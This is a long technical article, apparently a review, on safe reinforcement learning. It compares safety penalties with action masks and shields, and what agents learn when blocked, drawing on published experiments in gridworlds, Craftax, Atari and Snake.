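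If those invalid moves had been unsafe, most of the penalised agents would have ended up with a safe but useless policy. The experiment can't show how many accidents they would have had while learning, because the game ignores invalid moves and the published counts cover only the last ten games. It probably also exaggerates how much a safety penalty holds back exploration. At the canal only one move in four is unsafe, so a robot that avoids it can still try most of its moves.

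### How a penalty can suppress an action the agent needs

The safe route at the canal is north, east, east and south. Each time the robot drives into the water from the bank, the penalty lowers the score for going east there. But a neural network generalises between cells that look alike, and the foot of the bridge may look much like the rest of the bank. If it does, the penalty also makes the robot less likely to go east at the foot of the bridge, where it must go east to cross.

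Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for invalid actions in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Their example is a corridor with a staircase at the end. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so every update there lowers that action's score. By the time the agent reaches the stairs, it hardly ever tries "descend", the only action that would take it further.

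Their theorem describes a network by its last hidden layer, a list of numbers $\phi(s)$ for each state, from which it computes the score of each action as a weighted sum. At the start, all $n$ actions are equally likely. Suppose that action $a$ is invalid in every state the agent has visited so far, and worse in each of them than some valid action. Let $s^*$ be a state that the agent has not yet reached, where $a$ is valid. Update number $\tau$ then lowers the score of $a$ in $s^*$ by

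$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_\tau(a \mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the average is over the visited states $s$, and $|A_\tau(s,a)|$ measures how much worse $a$ is than the policy's average choice. The score therefore falls fastest when the agent often tries the action, the action is much worse than the alternatives, and the new state resembles the visited ones. The theorem requires $\kappa_\tau$ to be positive, so the new state must resemble the visited ones at least somewhat.

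If $K_T$ is the total drop over $T$ updates, the probability that the agent will choose $a$ when it first reaches $s^*$ satisfies

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

The probability of $a$ is at most its starting value, $1/n$, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the total drop in its score grows. This holds because the changes in all the scores add up to zero, so the sum in the denominator of the softmax cannot fall below its starting value. With 43 actions, a total drop of 5.5 lowers the probability from 0.023 to below 0.0001.

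A penalty for the action increases $|A_\tau(s,a)|$, so it should speed up suppression. But the theorem also applies without a penalty if the action wastes a turn the agent could have used better.

The bound guarantees only that suppression is exponential in $K_T$, which may grow slowly, whereas Zabounidis and colleagues describe it as exponential over training. The formula for $\kappa_\tau$ contains the action's current probability, so each update lowers the score by less as the action becomes rarer. If the new state looked exactly like the old ones and the action stayed equally bad, the probability would fall roughly in proportion to $1/T$. That is much slower than exponential decay, but it can still make a necessary action very rare.

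The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a lower limit on the action's probability with such a bonus:

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\Big)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the maximum reward and $\beta$ the weight of the bonus. Their largest network used $\beta = 0.002$ and $\gamma = 0.999$ in Craftax, the survival game in their main experiment. Even with a maximum reward of only 1, this gives a limit of $e^{-500{,}000}$, so the guarantee has no practical value at these settings. A larger bonus would protect the action better but slow down learning.

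Craftax has 43 actions and nine floors. An agent can descend only when it is standing on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. Invalid actions have no effect and carry no penalty, so this experiment compares masking invalid actions with leaving them available. In states where descending was possible, the unmasked agent's probability of doing so fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability was mostly between 0.5 and 1.

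Suppression made the unmasked agents learn much more slowly but lowered their final performance only a little. After a billion frames, the unmasked agent's return was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked agent. A simpler network without memory showed a larger gap, 26.9 against 30.4, but the difference almost disappeared in an easier version of the game.

The Craftax agents trained for 2,000 times as many steps as the µRTS agents, so some of the penalised µRTS agents might have recovered with much longer training.

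Zabounidis and colleagues' other environment, a series of rooms and corridors in the game MiniHack, comes closer to a test of penalties. By default, it gives a penalty of 0.01 for an invalid action that doesn't use up a turn. The agent's probability of opening a door when next to one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. The largest network still reached full reward, but it needed 84 per cent of its training to do so, compared with 63 per cent with a mask.

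Some of this spreading is desirable for an unsafe action, because a robot that falls into a pond can also learn to avoid a canal. Suppression does harm when the robot needs the same action in a place that looks similar, such as the foot of the bridge. Masking the action on the bank prevents that harm, but if the robot never falls in, it also learns nothing about water that it could apply elsewhere.

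### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón also let their masked agents play without the mask after training. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the 24-by-24 map, the agents selected an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón point out that these agents still did better than the penalised ones, which is true on the three larger maps. On the smallest map, the agent trained with a penalty of 0.01 earned 40 without ever using a mask.

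The game ignored those 150 mistakes, but if the mask had been keeping the agent out of a canal, the first mistake would have put it in the water.

In Craftax, the return of agents trained only with a mask fell to −0.9 when the mask was removed, whichever network they used. A point of health is worth 0.1 in this game, so an agent would score −0.9 if it lost nine points of health and achieved nothing. In MiniHack, the return fell from nearly 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. One likely cause is that the agents had not learned when an action was invalid. In one Craftax experiment, the masked agent's network gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 even where descending was impossible.

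The size of the collapse is harder to interpret. Zabounidis and colleagues compare these agents with others that have a trained classifier to predict which actions are valid, and attribute the collapse partly to the lack of one. It isn't clear whether the agents played with no mask or with the output of an untrained classifier, which could have blocked useful actions.

The scores also don't distinguish the effects of wasted moves from those of accidents. The Craftax mask blocks useless actions, such as crafting without materials, but it also stops the agent from walking into lava. Some unmasked agents may therefore have died in the way a safety mask is meant to prevent, but Zabounidis and colleagues don't report the causes of death.

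The classifier, which learned alongside the masked agent and then replaced the true mask with its predictions, largely solved the problem. The largest network earned 43.2 this way, compared with 48.8 when it kept the true mask and 43.9 for the agent that had trained without one. The predictions were about 99 per cent accurate, but overall accuracy was not enough. With a standard training method for the classifier, the return was only 21.2. The method that earned 43.2 gave more weight to the errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. A classifier that has to keep an agent out of lava would also need to give more weight to errors that could kill the agent, even if the agent rarely goes near the lava.

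## Where does a hard constraint get its knowledge, and when does it fail?

A mask keeps the delivery robot out of the canal only if somebody has already marked the moves that lead into it. Unlike a penalised robot, which has to fall in to learn about the water, a blocked robot needs that information from another source. Alshiekh and colleagues, who first used shields in reinforcement learning, call this requirement the main downside of their approach. They argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state, because without the information there is no way to know which actions to allow.

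How serious the problem is depends on whether the designer has a set of written rules and a rough model of the environment, a simulator, or only the data the agent collects while it learns.

### Written rules and a rough model

Alshiekh and colleagues start from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next step". In one of their examples, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after opening or closing the valve, the agent must leave it that way for at least three seconds.

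The shield also needs a model. In the tank, between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model doesn't include the probabilities of these flows or how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The agent has to learn about energy use by itself.

An algorithm combines the rule and the model into a game. The agent chooses the valve position, and an opponent chooses any flows that the model permits. The algorithm starts with all the states that obey the rule and repeatedly removes any state where no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. From the states that are left, the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever flows the opponent chooses. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

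The resulting limits are not in the rule itself. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. If the agent closes the valve at 3 litres, the tank could be empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

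Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the real environment never does anything the model rules out, the shielded agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, and always has at least one allowed action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

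Both guarantees depend on how good the model is. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 3 litres per second, the first guarantee no longer applies. The construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so from then on the shield allows every action. A vague model, by contrast, makes the shield too strict. If the designer knew only that the inflow was between 1 and 10 litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than 69 litres.

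In tests on two gridworlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest, the shielded agents did not break their safety rules. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In one gridworld, an unshielded agent with large penalties earned less reward than both a shielded agent and an unshielded agent with ordinary penalties. But the gridworld shields used exact models, and the Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A real robot would need reliable sensors to measure such quantities.

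### Looking ahead in a simulator

Atari games are so complicated that such a model is hard to write, but a shield can try out actions in the game's emulator. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) defines 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, and others are specific to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault.

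They first checked agents that other researchers had already trained, running each one from 30 slightly different starts. Only 72 of the 301 combinations of an agent and a property had no violations in any of the 30 runs. Every agent violated 24 of the properties.

They then added a shield that simulates the game for up to $H$ steps before each action. The shield blocks an action if no continuation of it stays safe for $H$ steps, then picks the agent's preferred action from those that remain. With $H=5$, both agents tested with the shield, a DQN and a newer variant called IQN, satisfied all the "shallow" properties in every run without further training. A property is shallow if the agent can always satisfy it by acting differently within the last 10 frames. In Assault, for example, the agent only has to stop firing just before the gun overheats.

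For 26 of the 43 properties with DQN, and 21 with IQN, every run contained a violation with or without the shield. One property in the game Bowling requires the player to hit at least one pin. The player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses, so by the time a five-step search can detect the miss, no action can prevent it.

Searching further ahead quickly takes too much computation. With $n$ actions, there are up to $n^H$ paths of $H$ steps to check. An Atari game has 18 actions, which gives about 1.9 million paths for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. The shield usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's preferred path first and searches for others only if that one is unsafe. Even so, searching over hundreds of frames is impractical.

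Giacobbe and colleagues shielded agents that had already been trained, so their results don't directly measure accidents during learning. Their method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and somebody has to define what counts as unsafe. For some properties, they wrote programs to detect particular colours and objects on the screen. Writing these programs took the most work and was the step most likely to go wrong.

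### Learning a model during training

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the emulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from the agent's experience to predict what will happen next. The agent still relies on an expert's labels to identify which states are violations. Before each action, the shield samples 512 possible futures from the world model. At the paper's settings, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over if more than five of these futures contain a violation.

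A small gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a robot into acid illustrates the danger of a short lookahead. A robot that looks two cells ahead sees no acid when it steps onto the belt, and then it can't get off. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore trained additional networks, called safety critics, to estimate the harm beyond the end of each simulated future. This extended the lookahead from 15 steps to 30, or about two seconds of play.

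| Game | Violations in training, no shield | Violations in training, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The shield reduced violations by 27 per cent in Assault and 69 per cent in Seaquest, but thousands remained. One reason is that the world model, the critics and the backup policy start untrained. The best score rose by 65 per cent in Assault and fell by 38 per cent in Seaquest, although Goodall and Belardinelli judge Seaquest performance over all of training to be comparable. They trained each agent only once, for a fifth of the usual number of frames, so the differences in score could easily be due to chance. The unshielded agent also received no separate penalty for violations, so the experiment doesn't compare blocking with penalising.

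*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that builds a simpler model of the environment while the agent learns. The algorithm records which actions led to which results and merges situations that have behaved alike over a long enough sequence. The shield can then block an action the agent has never tried if a similar one caused harm before. It treats all other untried actions as safe, because the agent could not explore otherwise.

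Over 30 runs, this led to about 77 per cent fewer training episodes in which a simulated racing car spun off the road. In a gridworld where a second robot moved at random, episodes with a collision fell by only 20 per cent, from 6,996 to 5,623. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation once its model covers everything the real system can do, but until then the agent still has accidents, and the model is built from them.

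### A constraint learned from accidents

ShieldPPO, an algorithm by Shperberg and colleagues, learns its constraint directly from accidents. It keeps a list of every state and action that has caused a catastrophe, and the shield blocks everything on the list. If the west bank of the canal is 40 cells long, the robot can fall in at most 40 times, once from each cell. In the stripped-down example with constant random exploration, the penalised robot fell in on one visit in 40, however long it trained. The list prevents repeated accidents much more reliably than a penalty does, but it doesn't prevent the first accident in each place. It therefore doesn't answer the objection against penalties, because it also needs accidents to learn.

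Agents that share a list can learn from each other's mistakes. In a gridworld with lava, ten agents with a shared list reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate lists, and made fewer mistakes as a group. A fleet of delivery robots with a shared list would need one fall per cell in total, instead of one per robot.

With a single agent, ShieldPPO was the only algorithm to find the best policy reliably. Ordinary PPO and two versions of a risk-averse algorithm mostly learned to stay where they were. The risk-averse agents had even fewer accidents than ShieldPPO, but they hardly ever completed the task. The setting favoured the list, though. The penalty for stepping into lava was 1,000 and the reward for reaching the goal was 10, and a penalty that large can easily discourage an agent from moving. Shperberg and colleagues also deliberately hid the lava from the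 agents so that they could not generalise from one patch to another.

A neural network could replace the list and generalise to places where nobody has fallen in yet. But it might also block safe actions, and even let the agent repeat an old mistake. The Blocker's failure in Road Runner shows that an agent can find harmful actions that are not blocked.

The list also has to contain the right action. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states, $s_1$ to $s_n$, in which both available actions lead to the next state and $s_n$ is a catastrophe. The mistake is the action that led to $s_1$. If the list contains only the last step, the agent will enter the chain again and find both actions blocked in $s_{n-1}$, when it can no longer avoid the catastrophe. ShieldPPO avoids this problem because the environment identifies the action that caused the catastrophe. In practice, somebody would have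 to run a simulator backwards or investigate the accident, as experts do after a plane crash.

### Learning a risk without taking it

When outcomes depend on chance, a single accident or success doesn't show whether an action is too risky. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with a case where the designer knows where each action can lead but not how likely each outcome is. The shield estimates a range for each probability and narrows it as data come in.

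Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but if it blocks too much, the agent can't collect the data that would narrow the range.

Collecting those data can cause many accidents. Suppose a move north along a slippery bank ends in the water 10 per cent of the time, which is within the designer's limit. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate such ranges, requires about 185 attempts to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 20 per cent. About 18 of those attempts would end in the water. Unless a robust shield gets these data from somewhere else, it will keep blocking a move that meets the limit.

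*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds shields from data collected in earlier runs or a simulator. In its experiments, when a shield used a single best estimate of each probability, errors in the estimates could let the agent exceed the safety limit. Shields that used a range for each probability kept agents within the limit, and those agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew. This is good evidence for using ranges, but someone must first collect the samples safely.

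### How small risks add up

Even a shield with exact probabilities can allow too much total risk. The adaptive shield calculates risk over a fixed number of future steps and doesn't count the risk the agent has already taken. Suppose it calculates three steps ahead with a risk limit of 5 per cent, and each step along the bank carries a 1 per cent risk of falling in. Three steps carry a risk of about 3 per cent, so the shield allows every step. After 100 steps, the probability that the robot has fallen in is 63 per cent.

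A limit on total risk creates a different problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can guarantee such a limit and also be maximally permissive, meaning that it leaves the agent every choice a safe policy might make. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, a traffic light sends the robot left or right with equal probability, and each side has a shortcut with an 8 per cent risk. Taking the shortcut only on the left gives a total risk of 4 per cent, as does taking it only on the right. A maximally permissive shield must therefore allow both shortcuts, but a robot that takes the shortcut whichever way it is sent has a total risk of 8 per cent.

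When the robot turns left, the shield's decision therefore depends on an assumption about what the robot would have done on the right. An optimistic shield allows both shortcuts and can exceed the limit, while a pessimistic one blocks both. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proposes "saturated" shields, which in this example would allow one shortcut and block the other. Saturated shields are safe and cannot allow anything more without breaking the guarantee, but the shortcut they block may be the better one.

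*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* seems to avoid the difficulty by giving the agent a risk budget to divide. Before the traffic light, the agent could assign a risk of 8 per cent to the left and 2 per cent to the right, which averages 5 per cent. It can then take the shortcut on the left but not on the right. The shield checks only the average, so the agent can choose which shortcut to keep.

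### When no safe action is left

If its model is correct, a shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues build never lets the agent enter a state without a safe action. Other shields need a fallback for when they find no safe action. Giacobbe and colleagues' Atari shield then returns control to the original agent, so it stops protecting the player when danger is closest.

The adaptive shield allows the safest available action and any other that is almost as safe. Suppose the robot is sliding on ice, and its chance of staying dry is 60 per cent if it steers north, 55 per cent south and 30 per cent west. A shield with a fixed threshold of 95 per cent would block all three. An adaptive shield with a tolerance of 10 percentage points allows north and south. That is better than blocking every action, but the robot may still choose south, which fails 45 per cent of the time.

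A shield can also fail when its map is perfect but its estimate of the robot's position is wrong. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extends shields to observations that arrive late, and tests them in a gridworld and a driving simulator. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) handles uncertain sensors by giving the shield a set of states the agent might be in. The number of possible sets grows exponentially, from about 1,000 with ten states to about a million with twenty, so it is more practical to compute the shield's output only for sets that occur. This method still needs a mathematical model of the part of the environment that matters for safety.

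A cautious shield can also allow fewer actions when the state is uncertain. If fog hides which bank the robot is on, going either east or west might end in the water. The shield has to block both, although one is safe.

### When a shield blocks too much

A simple safety rule for the canal would keep the robot at least one cell away from the water. The foot of the bridge is next to the water, so this rule also blocks the only dry route to the goal. The robot's best possible return falls from 7.29 to 0, however long it trains.

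When a shield blocks a safe action by mistake, the error is hard to notice because the agent's data never include what the action would have led to. A missed hazard is easier to notice, since the agent will probably have an accident there sooner or later, and somebody can then correct the shield.

Waga and colleagues measured how their learned shield affected the agents' final policies. The table shows four of their seven tasks. The safe share is the proportion of test episodes without a violation.

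| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield | Safe share, no shield | Safe share, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with a second robot | 0.37 | 0.07 | 80% | 73% |
| Walk to a goal along a pavement | 0.93 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% |
| Taxi in a small grid | −147.61 | −92.93 | 57% | 100% |
| Car racing | 375.53 | 622.07 | 100% | 100% |

In the gridworld, the shield reduced the agent's reward by four-fifths, and the final policy was also less safe. Waga and colleagues think this was probably because the algorithm treated some useful actions as similar to harmful ones and blocked them too. In the taxi and racing tasks, the shield improved the reward considerably, probably because it kept the agents from wasting time on harmful actions. A shield that learns by generalising therefore doesn't always over-block, but when it generalises wrongly it can greatly reduce the reward and make the policy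 less safe.

A stricter shield doesn't always prevent more accidents. Waga and colleagues tested safe padding, an earlier method that treats a state as safe only if every action in it is harmless. By that standard the agent often had no safe action, and it then explored as if it had no shield. In the gridworld, the agent collided in 7,322 training episodes with safe padding, compared with 6,996 without a shield.

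Some of the lost reward comes from the action the shield substitutes. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields commonly pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback, without considering how much reward the agent can earn afterwards. At the canal, such a shield might replace "east" with "west" and send the robot away from the bridge. Their shield simulates safe moves a few steps ahead and uses the results to adjust the agent's Q-values. In gridworlds, even a short simulation could identify the best path. The shield needs a model of the environment to run these simulations.

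## What does an agent learn from being blocked?

When the delivery robot proposes "east" and a shield sends "north" to its wheels instead, the learning algorithm has to record at least one of the two moves, along with a reward. What it records determines whether the robot learns to stop proposing east, which matters if somebody later removes the shield.

### Which action gets the credit?

Suppose the shield always replaces east with north, and the robot's Q-values start at 0. North is worth 7.29 because it leads over the bridge to the goal. The value the robot learns for east depends on how each replaced action is recorded.

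| What the robot records after proposing east | Value it learns for east |
|---|---|
| "North", with the result of going north | 0 (no update) |
| "East", with the result of going north | 7.29 |
| "East", with the result of going north and a penalty of 5 | 2.29 |

Alshiekh and colleagues always update the value of the executed action, and describe two options for updating the proposed action. One option gives the proposed action the same reward as the executed one. East and north then have the same value, so the robot has no reason to stop proposing east. This is harmless as long as the shield replaces every "east" with "north". But if somebody removes the shield and the robot breaks ties at random, it has a 50 per cent chance of driving into the canal on its next visit.

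The robot is right about the task it trained on. Alshiekh and colleagues' convergence argument treats the shield and the environment as a single Markov decision process, in which "east" does lead north.

The other option is to penalise the proposed action. The robot then learns from the penalty that going east is a bad choice, while the block keeps it out of the water. Penalties and blocking can therefore work together.

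The penalty can also be smaller with a shield. It otherwise has to exceed 1.71 to outweigh the advantage of the shortcut. Because the shielded robot can never take the shortcut, any penalty above zero makes east worth less than north, provided the Q-values are exact.

If the robot records only the executed action, the value of east stays where it started. This is harmless if values start at 0, but if they all start at 20, the robot proposes east on every visit. The shield blocks the move each time, so no update lowers that value, and the robot's first move without the shield takes it into the canal.

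The shield's choice of replacement also affects what the robot learns. If it replaces east with west, the robot needs six moves to reach the goal instead of four, so east is worth 5.90 even without a penalty. The robot then learns to prefer north, but only because proposing east wastes time.

The same thing can happen in the hot water tank. If the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed. Without a penalty, the agent credits "open" with the energy use of a closed valve.

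Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield must stay on under both options, because even penalised actions may remain in the final policy. Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment supports this, because the blocked agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone despite a penalty for every attempt.

A penalty for a blocked proposal can also make the agent worse at its task. In one gridworld, where an opponent circled the centre, Alshiekh and colleagues let some agents submit a ranked list of three moves. The shield executed the highest-ranked safe move, and the agent could learn about each rejected move in the same step. Only an agent that ranked three moves and received no penalties found the best path. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain why penalties led to worse paths.

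### Four ways of recording a blocked action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of blocking and recording on two control tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, and holding a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) at a fixed point despite random disturbances.

They compared masking with two ways of correcting an unsafe choice. Replacement substitutes a randomly chosen safe action, and projection substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. For replacement and projection, they tested four kinds of record:

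- the proposed action with the reward that followed
- the proposed action with that reward minus a penalty
- the executed action with the reward that followed
- both the penalised proposal and the executed action

They tested masking only with the first kind, because a masked agent never proposes an unsafe action. (A mask in Q-learning still needs one adjustment. When the algorithm looks up the highest value in the next state, it must ignore forbidden actions. If the untested value of east is 20, an ordinary update would value a move onto the bank at $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, and no later experience would correct it.)

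The experiments covered five combinations of learning algorithm and action type, with ten runs each. None of the blocked agents violated the safety condition, while the unblocked agents did so even after their learning had converged. The blocked agents also learned about as fast or faster, and earned more reward at the start of training.

On the quadrotor, the penalised proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection. Its average reward was also higher than that of the unblocked agents. Krasowski and colleagues used a simple constant penalty, but they warn that on other tasks the method may need careful tuning or may not work at all.

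Recording the executed action improved performance with projection but lowered it with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes the action more. The drop was most noticeable with PPO, which assumes that its own policy chose the recorded actions.

The canal example shows how this can go wrong with the simplest policy-gradient method. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step and none for reaching the goal, so a trip over the bridge has a return of about −4. The robot proposes east, the shield sends it north, and the algorithm records "north". With a learning rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.25 for each move, the update lowers the score of north and raises the score of east by $0.1 \times 4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$. Because the algorithm never records "east", no update lowers its score, and the robot proposes it more and more often. PPO reduces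 this drift by comparing each return with an expected one, but it still treats the recorded moves as a sample from its own policy.

The low intervention rate shows that the penalised agents had learned to propose mostly safe actions, but they may still need the block. If an agent needs one intervention in every 1,000 steps and each missed intervention causes a crash, it will crash about that often without the block.

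### How large should the penalty for a blocked proposal be?

A block that prevents an accident can still have drawbacks. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) gives the examples of sudden braking and aggressive steering. The paper's own shield brings a robot to a complete stop when necessary, and the robot may then need a long time to recover. A designer might therefore want the agent to avoid triggering the shield even if the shield will always be there.

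In a Safety Gym task where a robot has to press the correct button, a fixed penalty of 0.01 for using the shield didn't change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its performance on the task fell drastically.

A very large penalty for proposing actions that the shield blocks could likewise teach the robot at the canal to stay away from the bank, even though the shield would have stopped it from falling in.

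The difference between the tasks probably explains why a constant penalty worked on the quadrotor and not here. The quadrotor's task is to stay near its target, which also keeps it safe, so avoiding interventions helps it learn the task. The robot here has to go near obstacles to press buttons, so the easiest way for it to avoid interventions is to stop attempting the task.

Thumm and colleagues reduce interventions by changing actions before the robot moves. Their method checks whether the whole planned movement could trigger an emergency stop and, if so, either tries random alternatives until one passes or looks for a safe movement close to the original. Together with the shield, this led to good performance with no safety violations and few emergency stops. The agent doesn't have to learn which movements the shield would interrupt, so the method is mainly useful when these checks will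 remain available after training.

### What happens when the shield comes off?

Sometimes the block is available only during training, and the agent then has to act safely without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) gives the example of a safety mechanism that needs too much computation to run in normal use. The same problem arises when a human overseer can't watch the agent forever.

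Masked agents in µRTS and Craftax did much worse without their masks, but they had never received a penalty for a forbidden action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested whether penalties for blocked actions would solve this problem. It used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash into it.

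At each crossing, the shield estimates the risk of a collision in the next few steps for every available corridor. A strict shield blocks any corridor with a risk above 1 per cent, while a permissive one blocks only those above 50 per cent. If every corridor is too risky, the shield allows the safest one.

Könighofer and colleagues call a shield "informed" if it penalises the agent by 100 for each action it blocks. The agent receives these penalties whenever it reaches a crossing with blocked corridors, even if it wouldn't have chosen those corridors, so it gets more information than an agent penalised only for blocked actions it proposes.

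The DQN agents trained for 270,000 steps. One group received rewards of 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. These rewards encouraged the agents to take risks to cut off the other snake. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
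|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the agents performed about equally well, and the differences in wins are small enough to be due to chance. They lost only when the other snake finished its apples first, never through a collision.

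When the agents played without a shield, the one that had trained without a shield did best, winning 172 more games than the one that had trained with a shield and no penalties. Penalties from the strict shield closed a little under half of this gap, and those from the permissive shield closed a quarter. In tests without the shield during training, the agents that trained with one also had more collisions.

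The results were similar for a more cautious group of agents, which earned more for eating apples and nothing extra for cutting off the other snake. Penalties from the strict shield clearly reduced their collisions in unshielded play, but penalties from the permissive shield didn't help. The agents still collided more often than the agent trained without a shield.

However, the agents trained with a shield did better during training. The unshielded agent learned to avoid collisions by colliding, which is acceptable in Snake but not on a road. Even that agent won 43 more games with the shield on, so experiencing collisions hadn't made the shield unnecessary.

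Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shielded agents learned less from their penalties because a blocked action might not have led to a collision, and any collision could have been several moves away. An unshielded agent receives its penalty for the move that causes the crash.

The size of the penalties may also have been misleading. A corridor with a 2 per cent risk of collision carried the same penalty of 100 as one where a collision was certain, although an unshielded agent would lose only about 2 points on average from that risk. The agent therefore learned which corridors the strict shield would block, but not which were the most dangerous.

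A further reason is probably that the shield kept the agents from ever being almost trapped, so they had no experience of escaping. Without the shield, one bad move can put such an agent in a position that the unshielded agent has seen many times but it has never seen, so its Q-values there are little more than guesses.

### Ending the episode when the shield intervenes

Wagener, Boots and Cheng designed their algorithm, SAILR, to produce a policy that remains safe without the intervention mechanism. It needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting state with high probability, though that policy may be bad at the task. For every action, SAILR estimates the chance of an accident if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. Discounting gives later accidents less weight.

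Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be this estimate, and $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ the estimate for following the backup policy $\mu$ immediately. The backup policy takes over if

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small threshold. The rule therefore asks how much risk the action adds. If an accident is certain whatever the agent does, the difference is zero and the agent keeps control.

The agent's training data end at the intervention. The backup policy may then bring the robot to safety, but the algorithm records only that the agent proposed an unsafe action, received a reward of −1 and reached a final state with no further reward.

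SAILR assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so to apply it to the canal we reduce the reward for reaching the goal from 10 to 1. Going north is then worth 0.729, and proposing east is worth −1. The two actions have the same value in the no-penalty option that Alshiekh and colleagues describe. They differ under SAILR because the agent gets no credit for anything that happens after the rescue.

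An agent that finds the best policy for this modified task avoids interventions. If it never triggers one, removing the mechanism changes nothing. Wagener and colleagues extend this argument to policies that are only nearly optimal. Suppose the agent's return in the modified task is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return. Without interventions, its discounted probability of an accident is then at most

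$$\bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\; 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

where $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the estimated risk of following the backup policy from the start, and $\sigma$ measures how far the risk estimates may fall short of a cautious estimate. With accurate estimates and a threshold of zero, the agent is as safe as the backup policy, apart from $\varepsilon$.

The bound is demanding in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of only 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the permitted risk, and a threshold of 0.01 makes the bound useless. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 means coming within 0.05 of the best return, when returns can be as high as 100. A neural network is unlikely to achieve this on a difficult task, and nobody can easily check whether it has.

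The guarantee also has a price in reward. Compared with any other policy, the agent's return can fall short by up to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the discounted probability that the other policy would have triggered an intervention. If the best policy would do so with a probability of 1 per cent and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent may lose up to 2 points, plus $\varepsilon$. An overcautious intervention rule therefore leaves the agent with a worse policy even after the rule is gone, because the agent has learned to avoid everything the rule would have interrupted.

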